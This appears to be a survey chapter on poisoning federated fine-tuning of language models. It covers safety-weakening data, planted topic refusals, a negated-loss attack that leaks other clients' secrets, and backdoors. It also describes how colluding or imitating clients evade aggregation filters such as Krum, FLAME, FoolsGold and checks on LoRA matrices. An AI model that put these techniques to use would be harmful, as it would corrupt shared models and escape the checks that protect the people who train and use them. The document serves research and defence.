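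The main result, that the number of poisoned contributions matters more than how cleverly they are divided, should also carry over. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) provides some direct support, from experiments that tuned Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B with ten clients. With 10% of the examples poisoned, the backdoor's success rate rose from under 1% to over 60% as the number of affected clients went from one to four. The clients were honest and did not coordinate. More affected clients probably also meant more poison in total, so the experiment, like the early work on images, cannot separate the effect of the number of contributors from the effect of the amount they contribute.

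The exact gains and the layout effect probably won't carry over from images to text. Unlike a picture, a request has no fixed size, and its words can move. Attackers could split a trigger phrase by giving each client one word, but a single word might work almost as well as the whole phrase, as single bars did, or might be too common in ordinary text to work at all. Lian and colleagues list split triggers in federated instruction tuning as an open problem.

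It is also uncertain how attackers' changes combine under LoRA. The image studies averaged ordinary model parameters, so four attackers' changes simply added up. An averaged LoRA adapter also contains products of one client's matrix with another's, which could strengthen a shared backdoor or scramble it. Attackers who all start from the same backdoored adapter, as in CollaPois, would have nearly identical matrices and should lose little in the averaging, but attackers who train separately on different pieces could lose more.

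## Poisoned client data in federated fine-tuning of language models

A malicious client can do a lot of harm while following the training procedure exactly. It trains the shared adapter with the usual loss for the number of steps the server sets, but on text designed to corrupt the model. The server receives only the resulting update, which the client has computed correctly from bad data.

Researchers have tested four goals for a malicious client: making the model answer harmful requests, making it refuse harmless ones, making it reveal other clients' data, and planting a backdoor. In the federated experiments on data leakage, the malicious client also changed its training loss, so those results show the effects of update poisoning rather than data poisoning alone.

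### Weakening safety training

*Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to show that malicious clients can undo a federated language model's safeguards through training data alone. Ten clients with 500 examples each tuned Llama2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, over 100 rounds. Seven clients trained on conversations between people and chatbots from LMSYS-Chat or WildChat. The other three trained on harmful requests paired with answers that complied. They took these pairs from Beavertails, a public dataset that labels unsafe answers, or had another language model write them.

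The three attackers shared a goal and used the same kind of data, but did not divide the work. The server drew three clients per round, so about 71% of rounds included at least one attacker. Ye and colleagues then sent the finished model a standard set of harmful requests and used MD-Judge, a language model trained for the purpose, to classify each answer as safe or unsafe.

| Honest clients' data | Attackers' data | Safe answers | Helpfulness score |
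|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat | No attack | 66.2% | 4.19 |
| LMSYS-Chat | Beavertails | 26.0% | 4.14 |
| LMSYS-Chat | Written by a model | 11.4% | 4.19 |
| WildChat | No attack | 43.3% | 4.75 |
| WildChat | Beavertails | 12.3% | 4.54 |
| WildChat | Written by a model | 5.8% | 4.40 |

The helpfulness score, measured on ordinary questions, hardly changed with LMSYS-Chat and fell slightly with WildChat. A group that tested only helpfulness would probably miss the attack. A safety test would find it, because this attack has no trigger and the damage appears on any harmful request.

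Ye and colleagues repeated the attack with 50 and 100 clients, and the share of safe answers fell from about 55% to about 10%. This shows that the attack works in larger groups, but 30% of the clients were still malicious, which is a large share. The tests don't show that a much smaller share would be enough.

The models were also not very safe to begin with. Ye and colleagues started from the pretrained version of Llama2-7B, so most of its caution had to come from whatever refusals the honest clients' conversations contained. A little deliberate safety data makes a large difference. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025) also tuned Llama2-7B with ten clients of 500 examples each, and without attackers its MD-Judge score was 38.5. The score was 95 when 15 of each client's examples (3%) taught safe behaviour.

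The malicious updates are hard to recognise. Examples that answer harmful requests and examples that answer ordinary ones both train the model to reply directly and in detail. Ye and colleagues found that the updates from honest and malicious clients did not form clearly separate groups. They proposed that the server repair the finished model with further training on safe examples instead of looking for the attackers.

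### Refusals on a chosen topic

Al Mamun and colleagues made a model refuse ordinary questions on topics of the attacker's choice. They targeted men, the Democratic Party, gamers and lawyers. They paired questions about a target with polite refusals, and the same questions about comparable groups with normal answers, so that the model would refuse based on the topic rather than the type of question.

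In the federated version, all ten clients took part in each of 30 rounds, and 10% of clients were malicious. When the attacker changed only its data, the model refused 58.75% of questions about the targets, averaged over the four topics. When the attacker also gave the refusals extra weight in its training loss, which is update poisoning, the refusal rate rose by only 7.5 points, to 66.25%. In both cases the model refused fewer than 10% of questions on other topics.

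When two of ten clients were malicious and both targeted the Democratic Party, the model refused 95% of questions about the party with data poisoning and 98% with the altered loss. The researchers describe no division of work between the two clients. Comparing the 95% with the 58.75% for one attacker overstates the benefit of a second, because the 58.75% is an average over four topics and the 95% is for a single topic. Altering the loss also made this attack more precise, as the model refused 2% of questions on other topics, compared with 13% under data poisoning. Each of four server-side defences left the refusal rate on the target at 91% or more.

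The same researchers also tested central training, in which one organization trains on all the data. Llama2-7B refused 68% of questions about the four targets when 200 of 10,000 training examples were refusals, and 90.5% when 1,200 were. The federated refusal rate of 58.75% is low by comparison, given that one client in ten supplies up to a tenth of the training data. Averaging with nine honest clients probably weakened the attack, although the two set-ups also differ in how long the model trained. Narrower targets needed less poison. When the attacker wanted refusals only in a limited context, such as one political party's healthcare policy, poisoning 0.2% of the data produced a refusal rate of 73%.

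To explain why refusals are easy to plant, Al Mamun and colleagues calculated how far the model's behaviour has to move. Suppose the model refuses a certain question with probability $p$, and the attacker wants it to refuse with probability $\alpha$. The smallest change to the model's distribution of answers that achieves this, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

$$D(\alpha \,\|\, p) = \alpha \ln\frac{\alpha}{p} + (1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{1-p}$$

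Raising the probability of a refusal from 1% to 90% requires a change of about 3.8 on this scale. Raising the probability of an unusual answer from 0.01% to 90% requires a change of about 8.0, or more if the attacker also wants to change the wording of such answers. A model with some safety training already produces some refusals, so an attacker who wants more of them has to change it less.

The argument depends on that head start. The researchers also state that refusal requires a smaller change to the model whenever the alternative needs new wording, but this is too strong, because a refusal that was initially much rarer than the alternative could require a larger one. Their measurements do fit the main idea, since with two attackers among ten clients, the refusal updates were closer to the previous shared model than the honest updates were.

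Planted refusals can also persist through further training on harmless data. In central training, the researchers further tuned a poisoned model on 1,000 harmless instructions about cricket. After 150 passes, the model still refused 26% to 27% of questions about the Democratic Party and men, and 19% to 20% of questions about gamers and lawyers.

### Leaking another client's data

Federated training is meant to keep each client's data private. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) showed that a malicious client can make the shared model memorise private details the attacker has never seen, and then extract them by querying the model.

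Suppose an honest client's data includes a record that gives Alice's social security number. The attacker knows what such records look like but does not know the number. It writes records of the same form with random wrong numbers and trains its model to consider them unlikely. The honest client meanwhile trains on the true number, which makes that number more likely. After averaging, the true number stands out sharply from the alternatives. The attacker's training objective is

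$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \sum_{\text{ordinary examples}} \mathcal{L}(y \mid x) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{\text{wrong values}} \mathcal{L}(s' \mid x)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual loss, $x$ is the text before the answer, $y$ is the correct continuation, $s'$ is a wrong value and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the attack. The minus sign makes training raise the loss on the wrong values instead of lowering it. Ordinary training has no such term, so a client that uses it is no longer following the procedure.

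In the federated experiments, one of ten clients was malicious and targeted 100 secrets held by the others. The clients trained for 80 rounds. The researchers tested nine language models, from an 82-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to Llama2 with 13 billion parameters. They counted a secret as strongly exposed if the model, given the right opening text, assigned it a probability above 50%, so two attempts would recover it at least 75% of the time. The attack strongly exposed 83% to 100% of the secrets, depending on the model, compared with 0% to 7% without the attack. Scores on six standard reasoning tests changed little on average for most models.

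A text-only version of the attack adds crafted wording to the false records so that ordinary training on them has roughly the same effect as the minus sign. In central training, it strongly exposed 54% to 76% of secrets in the six smaller models and 98% to 100% in the three Llama models. The researchers did not test this version in federated training. More poison did not always help. In a test on one secret with a small GPT-2 model, 100 false records worked better than 50, 500 or 1,000.

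The usual protection against leaks is differential privacy, which limits how much any single example can affect training and adds random noise. It stopped the poisoned model from producing the secret directly. Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues then tried to extract the secret by comparing the model's loss on many candidate numbers, and concluded that differential privacy as commonly used is not enough. Their evidence is thin because it comes from one secret in one small, centrally trained model, and the true number ranked first only when the noise was too weak to give any formal guarantee. At the three noise levels that did give a guarantee, the true number never ranked in the top five, though the noise also made the model much worse.

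### Planting a backdoor

According to *FedGraph* (2026), the effect of backdoor attacks on federated fine-tuning of language models has been little studied. Some of the direct evidence comes from experiments in which Zhao and colleagues scattered poisoned examples across honest clients' data.

In an experiment with an image model, a backdoor worked more often when more of the clients were malicious. Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Federated Art Chase*, had ten clients tune the last layer of a small sketch classifier, with all ten taking part in each of 50 rounds. The malicious clients followed the training procedure, but each put the same trigger on 20% of its own pictures. The backdoor worked 0.7% of the time with one malicious client, 21.9% with three, 31.3% with five and 54.7% with all ten.

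The same researchers also tried an attack without a trigger, in which malicious clients relabelled all their drawings of circles as doughnuts. Three malicious clients made the model mistake 12.6% of circles for doughnuts. Five malicious clients had no effect, because they happened to hold only 21% of the circles in the training data, whereas the three held 64%. The number of attackers mattered less than how much of the relevant data they controlled. The same may be true of language models, in which case a model would be easier to mislead on a topic that few honest clients have text about, even if most clients were honest.

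### The 250-document result

Earlier studies of poisoned pretraining, the stage in which a language model first learns from a large collection of text, assumed that an attacker controls some percentage of that text. Under that assumption, an attacker would need more poisoned text for larger models, because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They generally matched the amount of text to the size of the model, and placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in it.

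The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger. The researchers measured success by how much less predictable the text became when the trigger was present. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which was 0.0035% of the usual training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

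The pattern was similar in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. They varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the backdoor's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Experiments with GPT-3.5-turbo gave the same result. In all these tests, training was centralized and a single attacker with a fixed number of poisoned examples was enough.

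This is probably because clean text does not contain the trigger, so adding more of it does little to teach the model the opposite behaviour. Attacks without a trigger lack this advantage. Correctly labelled circles contradict circles labelled as doughnuts, and refusals in honest clients' data contradict the examples in Ye and colleagues' attack. The 250-document result is therefore weak evidence of how many examples an attacker would need to weaken a model's safety training in general.

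Later training can also remove a backdoor. Souly and colleagues planted one that switched a model's language from English to German, and further clean pretraining slowly weakened it. The later training that turns a model into an assistant also removed their pretraining backdoors, though they tested this only on fairly small models. For clients that jointly tune an existing model, poison in their own data is probably a greater risk than documents planted in its pretraining data years earlier.

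### A fixed number of examples over many clients

If a fixed number of poisoned examples is enough to compromise a model, an attacker can spread them across many clients. Suppose 50 clients hold 500 examples each, and 250 of the total are poisoned. If the attacker spreads them evenly, each client holds five, or 1% of its data. A client that reads 20 of its examples at random has an 18.5% chance of seeing a poisoned one. If one client held all 250, half its data would be poisoned, and a check of 20 examples would almost certainly find some.

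If all 50 clients made this check, about nine would see a poisoned example. Most of those would see only one odd entry, and because the clients do not share their text, they might never notice that the entries match.

Spreading the examples also affects how they reach the shared model. If each poisoned example moves a client's model by about the same small amount $g$, and all $K$ clients take part with equal weight, then the poison moves the shared model in one round by

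$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\, g = \frac{P}{K}\, g$$

where $p_k$ is the number of poisoned examples that client $k$ holds and $P$ is the total. With 250 examples and 50 clients, the result is $5g$ whether each client holds five or one client holds them all. A central trainer that passed over the same data once would move its model by $250g$. Averaging shrinks the effect of clean examples in the same proportion, so the poison loses no ground to them, but the model needs more rounds to absorb either.

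By this estimate, the poison would still move the model by $5g$ per round if each of the 50 clients doubled its clean data, but by only $0.5g$ if the group grew to 500 clients with the same 250 poisoned examples among them. The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs might therefore stay constant as clients collect more data but rise as more clients join.

The estimate leaves out effects that could be large. A model learns less from each further example of the same kind, so 250 examples on one client would probably move its model by less than $250g$, which favours spreading. Souly and colleagues found that poison was less efficient when many poisoned examples fell into the same training batch. They suspect that a backdoor needs a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data. Spreading the examples over clients puts fewer in each batch, but the clients train in parallel,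 so their steps do not build on one another until the server averages their updates.

Nobody appears to have tested this in federated training. In the nearest experiment, Zhao, Hu and Liu poisoned the data of one to four honest clients out of ten, but they set the amount of poison as a percentage. A direct test would keep the number of poisoned examples fixed while varying the amount of clean data and the number of clients separately. It would also need larger groups than researchers have usually used for language models. In a group with 25,000 examples, 250 poisoned examples are 1% of the data, about 290 times the share for the smallest model in the pretraining experiments and about 6,000 times the share for the largest.

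### Poison at successive training stages

Different parties may also supply the data for different stages of training. After instruction tuning, developers usually train a model on preference data, which consists of pairs of answers to the same request with one marked as better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model directly on these pairs. An older method first trains a separate reward model on the pairs to score answers, then uses an algorithm called PPO to train the language model to get high scores.

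*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when attackers poison more than one of these stages. The experiments used Llama-3 8B and three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, all centrally trained. The backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger phrase. Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples in the instruction-tuning data (2%) gave the backdoor a success rate above 90% at the end of that stage. Clean preference training then reduced the rate to almost zero.

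The backdoor had become inactive, but some trace of it remained. On the smallest Qwen3 model, Sanderson and colleagues compared several ways of dividing the poison between instruction tuning and DPO:

| Refusal examples poisoned | Preference pairs poisoned | Success rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues describe 0.5% plus 1% as the same total budget as 1.5%, but the percentages refer to different datasets, so the number of poisoned examples may have differed. Half a percent of the refusals is about 23 examples. If the preference dataset had more than 4,500 pairs, the attacker using both stages needed fewer poisoned examples in total, which would make the result more striking.

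With PPO, the two stages depended on each other more strongly. Poisoning either stage alone had almost no effect, but poisoning both produced a working backdoor in the larger models. A developer who tested each source of poison separately would have judged both harmless. The combined attack failed on the smallest model.

These results come from a single attacker who used the same trigger at both stages, although the paper presents them as collaboration between several attackers. Sanderson and colleagues also tested, on Llama-3 8B, two attackers who did not know about each other and used different triggers. Their backdoors did not strengthen each other, and when a request contained both triggers, the later attacker's backdoor dominated. Separate attackers would therefore have to agree on a trigger to strengthen each other's backdoors. They would also need any training stages between theirs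 not to suppress the backdoor. When clean DPO came between poisoned instruction tuning and poisoned PPO, it largely suppressed the backdoor, and the later poison could not revive it.

### Same poison or divided work

When several clients train on the same kind of poisoned text, they are interchangeable. If one drops out, the attack loses some weight and some examples but otherwise works as before. This is true of the three clients in Ye and colleagues' attack and, as far as their description goes, of the two that planted refusals about the Democratic Party. Such attackers hardly need to communicate. People who dislike the same political party could poison a model in the same direction without having met.

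In a real division of labour, attackers make different contributions that depend on one another. Poisoning instruction tuning and then the reward model fits this description, since neither step worked alone. Two parties could split the steps if they agreed on a trigger in advance. The leakage attack also has two interdependent parts, but the victim unknowingly supplies one of them by training on the true secret.

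None of the language-model experiments described here had malicious clients divide a task within the same stage of training. Testing whether dividing the work helps would require a matched comparison like the one Lian and colleagues made for split triggers in image models. Clients attacking a language model could also divide the work in ways other than splitting a trigger. For example, one client could weaken the model's refusals in general while another taught it to comply after a trigger. It is unclear whether averaging would combine the two effects or let one overwhelm the other.

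## Filtering client updates, and how coordinated updates get through

The server in federated training cannot read the clients' text, but it normally receives each client's update and can choose how to combine them. Robust aggregation rules limit the influence of a malicious minority, usually by comparing the updates in a round and discarding, shrinking or outvoting the unusual ones. These rules work well against a client that sends an extreme update, but much less well against several clients that agree to send moderate ones. Language models make the comparison harder because each update has millions of entries and honest clients' updates differ a lot.

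### The median and the trimmed mean

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analysed two simple rules in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*. In computer science, a "Byzantine" participant is one that may send anything. They assumed that the malicious clients know the whole system and can collude.

Both rules treat every parameter separately. If $x_k^i$ is the value that client $i$ sends for parameter $k$, and there are $m$ clients, the coordinate-wise median is

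$$g_k = \operatorname{med}\{x_k^1, \dots, x_k^m\}$$

The coordinate-wise trimmed mean drops the largest and the smallest values, a fraction $\beta$ at each end, and averages the remaining set $U_k$:

$$g_k = \frac{1}{(1-2\beta)\,m}\sum_{x \in U_k} x$$

Neither formula uses the number of examples a client holds, so a client cannot gain weight by claiming more data.

Suppose six honest clients send 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 for some parameter. Their mean and median are both 1.0. If four colluders each send 100, the mean of the ten values jumps to 40.6, while the median, halfway between the fifth and sixth values, is 1.3. A trimmed mean that drops four values at each end also gives 1.3. If it drops only two at each end, two of the 100s remain and the result is 34.1, so the server needs a good estimate of the number of attackers.

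If the colluders send 1.4 instead of 100, the median is still 1.3. An honest client also sent 1.4, so a search for outliers would find nothing. The median limits how far colluders can shift the result, but it does worse than FedAvg against this modest attack, since the plain mean of these ten values is only 1.16.

The cap depends on how many attackers collude. One attacker who joins the six honest clients cannot move the median from 1.0, whatever value it sends. Two attackers can raise it to 1.1, three to 1.2 and five to 1.4. With six, half of the clients are malicious and the cap disappears, so if they all send 100, the median is 50.7.

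Yin and colleagues proved how well these rules can work under good conditions. If each client holds $n$ examples and a fraction $\alpha$ of the clients is malicious, the error of the trimmed mean is, leaving out constants and logarithms, of the order

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}}$$

and no method can do better. The second term is ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as more clients join. The first is the attackers' contribution, and it stays the same as long as the malicious fraction does. The proof of optimality assumes that the error surface is shaped like a single bowl, that all honest clients draw their data from the same source, and that they send one gradient per round. Federated tuning of a language model usually meets none of these conditions.

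The guarantees for the median and the trimmed mean also worsen as models grow. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) compares the two rules with better estimators under a weaker assumption about honest gradients. In the worst case, the error of the two rules grows like $\sigma\sqrt{\epsilon d}$, where $\epsilon$ is the malicious share, $d$ the number of parameters and $\sigma$ a measure of how much honest gradients vary. The best achievable error is $\sigma\sqrt{\epsilon}$. For an adapter with 16,777,216 parameters, the size used in the *FedGraph* experiments described below, the worst-case error is 4,096 times the optimum. Colluders can cause a large total error by shifting every parameter slightly, keeping each shift within the honest range. Real updates may be far from the worst case, but the guarantee is too loose to be much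 use for a model of that size.

### Rules that compare whole updates

Krum looks at an update as a single point in space and favours points with close neighbours. If $u_i$ is client $i$'s update and the server allows for $f$ malicious clients, the score of each update is

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert u_i - u_j \rVert^2$$

where $N_i$ contains the $m - f - 2$ updates nearest to $u_i$. The server adopts the update with the lowest score and ignores the rest. A variant, Multi-Krum, averages several low-scoring updates.

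Krum's guarantee requires $m > 2f + 2$, so it holds for three malicious clients out of nine but not four out of ten. Even within that limit, colluders can get through by sending identical updates, which always lets them be closer to one another than honest clients are. Removing one colluder from the example above leaves six honest clients and three colluders. If the colluders send 100, Krum picks 1.0, the best possible answer. If they send 1.4, each has three neighbours with the same value and a fourth at 1.2, for a score of 0.04. The honest clients at 1.0 score 0.24, so Krum picks 1.4.

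Norm clipping limits the length of each update to a bound $C$:

$$\tilde{u}_i = u_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert u_i \rVert}\right)$$

The server then averages the clipped updates and usually adds random noise to weaken any remaining backdoor. Clipping stops model replacement, but it limits only the size of an update, not its direction. If $C = 1.3$ and four of the ten clients collude by sending −100, each malicious value shrinks to −1.3, but the mean of the ten values is still only 0.07, so the honest clients' progress is almost entirely lost.

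The noise level is also hard to set. *FedGraph* tested noise at a strength typical of differential privacy on a language model. The noise cut the success rates of five backdoors to 0%, but the model's output became nonsense.

FLAME combines clustering, clipping and noise. The server measures the angle between every pair of updates, looks for a cluster that contains more than half of the clients, and rejects every update outside it. It then clips the remaining updates to the median length $S$ and adds noise with a standard deviation proportional to $S$. The server recalculates $S$ in each round, so nobody has to choose $C$ in advance.

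FLTrust gives the server an opinion of its own. The server collects a small clean dataset, trains on it in every round and obtains a reference update $u_0$. Each client's trust score is the cosine of the angle between its update and the reference, or zero if the cosine is negative. The server rescales all updates to the length of the reference and averages them by trust:

$$t_i = \max\big(0, \cos(u_i, u_0)\big), \qquad g = \frac{1}{\sum_i t_i}\sum_i t_i\, \frac{\lVert u_0 \rVert}{\lVert u_i \rVert}\, u_i$$

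An update that points against the reference gets no weight, but one that points partly sideways still gets some. If six honest updates match the reference exactly and four colluders all point 45 degrees away from it in the same direction, each colluder has a trust score of 0.71. The combined update then has a sideways component 23% as long as the reference. This could matter for backdoors, because the clean dataset contains no examples with the trigger, so the reference provides little information about how the model should treat them.

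FoolsGold works the opposite way from Krum and penalises similarity. The server adds up each client's updates over all rounds so far to get a history $H_i$, and compares it with the most similar history of any other client. Leaving out some adjustments that protect honest clients, the weight is

$$w_i \approx 1 - \max_{j \neq i} \cos(H_i, H_j)$$

Fake clients that all push the model in the same direction have nearly identical update histories, so they lose nearly all their weight, however many there are. Honest clients with very similar data would lose weight too, and this method can't detect a lone attacker because no other client has a similar history.

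These rules need different information, as Lian and colleagues show by listing what each defence observes. They also tolerate different numbers of attackers.

| Rule | What the server must observe | Malicious share it tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| Median | Every client's value for every parameter | Less than half |
| Trimmed mean | The same | At most the fraction trimmed at each end |
| Krum | Distances between individual updates | $f$ clients, if there are more than $2f + 2$ in all |
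| Clipping with noise | The length of each update | No sharp limit; the possible damage grows with the share |
| FLAME | The direction and length of each update | Less than half |
| FLTrust | Each update, and a small clean dataset | No majority needed, if the clean data represent the task |
| FoolsGold | Each client's updates, linked across rounds | Any number of similar attackers, if honest clients differ |

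The shares in the table describe when a rule keeps working as designed. A group smaller than those shares can still do harm, as the colluders at 1.4 show.

### Harm in the sum

A filter inspects updates one at a time or in pairs, but the shared model changes according to their sum. Lian and colleagues describe this as a mismatch between what a defence measures and what it protects. Colluders can choose updates that each look ordinary but add up to the change they want.

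Suppose a filter rejects every update longer than 1.5, and moving the model to the attackers' target takes a total push of 4. One client can't deliver that in a single round, but four clients can by each sending an update of length 1. Colluders can also avoid FoolsGold by adding differences to their updates that cancel out in the sum. Their update histories then look unrelated, but their combined effect on the model is unchanged.

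Published attacks use both ideas. One, tested with up to 30% of clients malicious, shrinks each malicious update while keeping their sum fixed. Another rotates and rescales the updates from four malicious clients out of ten to get them past FLAME. In both tests, all the attackers took part in every round.

If one colluder is absent, its part of the sum is missing and the disguises no longer cancel. A particular group of colluders is rarely complete when a server draws a few clients at random from a large pool, but it is always complete when ten companies tune a language model together and all of them take part in every round.

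Filters still make such attacks harder, because the attackers must move the model slowly or control more clients while honest updates counteract theirs. But if every malicious update is one that an honest client might have sent, no test of individual updates can reliably tell them apart from honest ones. Lian and colleagues found that researchers have barely tested checks on the combined update, or on the model's behaviour, against this kind of collusion.

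### Updates that imitate honest ones

Attackers who can read honest clients' updates can learn what normal updates look like. A group at the University of Cambridge used this to develop an attack called graph-representation poisoning. The attacker represents honest updates as a graph, a set of items with links between those that vary together, and trains a small neural network on it. The attacker then uses the neural network to search for a harmful update that has the same pattern of relations and whose distance and angle to the other updates stay within the usual range.

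Cai, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Graph Representation-based Model Poisoning on Federated Large Language Models*, tested the attack with six clients, two of them malicious. The clients trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to sort news articles by subject. The attackers wanted the model to classify business articles containing words such as "stock" or "profit" as sports. The attack's success rate stayed below 2% while they held back at first, then rose to 60%, with overall accuracy remaining around 83%. The server's filter, which flagged updates with unusual cosine similarity, never flagged either attacker.

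Later versions of the attack tried only to make the model worse. In *Graph Representation-Based Model Poisoning on the Heterogeneous Internet of Agents* (Cai, Dong and colleagues, 2025), two of the seven clients were malicious. DistilBERT's average accuracy on news articles fell from about 92% to 81.7%. The accuracy of Pythia, a 160-million-parameter model, dropped sharply from about 89% and then fluctuated between 25% and 70%.

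The most recent experiments, by Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Representation Learning Augmented Model Manipulation on Federated Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, also had two malicious and five honest clients, and added a larger model and a second dataset of questions sorted by topic:

| Model | Parameters | Loss of accuracy on news | Loss of accuracy on questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 67 million | about 10 points | about 8 points |
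| Pythia | 160 million | about 26 points | about 13 points |
| Qwen2.5 | 500 million | about 6 points | about 11 points |

Training more parameters did not consistently make a model more vulnerable. On the topic questions, DistilBERT's accuracy under attack was 63% with a small adapter and 53% when the clients trained the whole model. For Qwen2.5, a larger adapter raised accuracy under attack from 54% to 60%, compared with 68% without an attack.

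The evidence that these updates evade filters is weaker than the papers suggest. Only the six-client experiment included a filter, a single threshold on cosine similarity. In the other two studies, the researchers showed that malicious and honest updates had overlapping distances and angles, and concluded that filters would miss the malicious ones. That is plausible, but nobody tested Krum, FLAME or FoolsGold. The attackers also had to read honest clients' updates before sending their own, for example by listening to wireless traffic, which ordinary encryption should prevent. Testing Pythia on the server with a few hundred labelled articles would immediately reveal that its accuracy had collapsed, however normal the updates looked. The targeted attack on business news is more worrying in practice because most of the model's answers stayed correct.

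The 2026 study also tested a simpler imitation, built from the average of the honest updates. It was easier to detect because it was too typical. Its distance from the combined update was about 60% smaller than an honest client's, and its cosine similarity to the other updates was about 80% higher.

Attackers can also hide poison by confining it to a small part of the network. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning with A Pill*, did this and filled in the rest of the update with an estimate of what an honest client would send. A filter that reduces an update to one length or one angle then mostly measures parameters that the attacker has not poisoned. They modified four existing attacks in this way and tested them against eight defences, including Multi-Krum, the median, the trimmed mean, FLTrust and FLAME. In these attacks, one attacker controls some of the clients and tries to raise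 the model's error rate. The modification more than doubled the error rate on average, and in some cases raised it sevenfold.

### The gap between LoRA's two matrices

The server usually averages a LoRA adapter's matrices $B$ and $A$ separately. If one client sends 1 and 1 and another sends −1 and −1, both have learned the correction $BA = 1$, but their matrices cancel out when averaged. A malicious client could use this to erase what an honest client has learned. Its matrices have the normal size and the correct product, so checking those would not reveal the attack. In this example, the server could detect it by comparing the signs of the clients' matrices or by multiplying the averaged matrices.

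Checking $A$ and $B$ separately can also miss a malicious update. Suppose one honest client sends $B = 2$ and $A = 0.5$, and another sends $B = 0.5$ and $A = 2$. Both have learned the same correction, $BA = 1$. A malicious client that sends $B = 2$ and $A = 2$ uses only values that honest clients also sent, but its correction is $BA = 4$. An attacker has far more options when $A$ and $B$ are matrices rather than single numbers, because the direction of the product depends on how their rows and columns line up as well as on their size.

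*Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents gradient assembly poisoning, an attack that exploits this gap. In each of many rounds, a malicious client chooses two matrices that each resemble honest ones but whose product pushes the model towards a harmful target. Servers also tend to check each layer of the network separately, so small shifts in many layers can escape notice. The malicious clients are a minority and act independently, and a single one can exploit the gap without any training data.

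The researchers tested LLaMA models with 7 to 33 billion parameters, ChatGLM-6B and GPT-2. The attack lowered the quality of answers without making them obviously broken. On the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, a score for overlap with reference answers fell from 0.83 to 0.71, while long answers mostly kept their length. ChatGLM-6B was more vulnerable, and its count of grammar errors rose from 3.9 to 13.3. Dong, Xu and colleagues report that standard anomaly filters did not detect the malicious updates.

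They call the weakness irreducible in systems that handle the matrices separately, though they acknowledge that a server could examine the products and that designers usually avoid this to keep the system simple. It need not be expensive. A server can compute the similarity of two clients' products without ever writing the products out:

$$\langle B_iA_i,\, B_jA_j\rangle = \operatorname{tr}\big((B_i^{\top}B_j)(A_jA_i^{\top})\big)$$

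The two matrices in brackets on the right are each only $r$ by $r$, where $r$ is the rank of the adapter. For the GPT-3 matrices mentioned earlier, a rank of 4 means working with 4 by 4 matrices instead of 12,288 by 12,288 ones. Distances, angles and lengths can all be computed from such similarities, so Krum or clipping could work on the products. This fixes the checking but not the averaging, for which the server would have to average the products themselves or stack the clients' matrices, as FLoRA does. Colluders could still imitate honest products, as they can imitate any other kind of update.

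### Looking for too much agreement

*FedGraph*, a defence from 2026 designed for federated language models, turns the usual search for outliers around. Honest clients have different data and tend to send different updates. Clients that plant the same backdoor share a goal, and their updates are often suspiciously alike. In each round the server proceeds as follows:

1. It compares every pair of updates and links two clients if the cosine similarity of their updates is above 0.8.
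2. It describes each client by three numbers: how many links it has, how often it lies on the shortest path between two others, and how close it is to everyone else in the network.
3. It groups clients with similar descriptions and looks for a group that contains more than half of them.
4. It gives clients outside that group zero weight and averages the rest.

In one recorded round, four malicious clients were all linked to one another and six honest clients had no links. In another, the honest clients also formed a tight group, with five links each, while the attackers had three each. In both rounds, the three numbers separated the attackers from the honest clients, and the majority requirement determined which group to keep.

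The experiments used 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, with ten clients that all took part in every round. Up to four clients were malicious. They poisoned half of their data with the same backdoor and enlarged their updates by 20%, combining data poisoning with mild update poisoning. The attackers shared a goal but did not divide the work or adjust their updates to one another.

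In the test where a trigger made Llama insult the user, FedGraph flagged 95.5% of malicious updates and 2.3% of honest ones, averaged over five kinds of trigger. FLAME flagged about 19% of malicious updates and half of the honest ones. FreqFed, another clustering defence, did little better. Rejecting mostly honest clients can leave the attackers with more weight than they had under FedAvg. In the 875-run comparison on image models, by contrast, filters of this type nearly stopped the attacks on simple tasks. A likely reason for the difference is that honest updates vary widely in language-model tuning.

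The table gives the range over the five kinds of trigger. Its last row comes from the insult test.

| Malicious clients out of ten | Malicious updates flagged | Attack success rate, no defence | Attack success rate, FedGraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30–40% | 0–37% | 0–1% |
| 2 | 80–90% | 2–36% | 0% |
| 3 | 17–80% | 4–73% | 0%, but 34% for one trigger |
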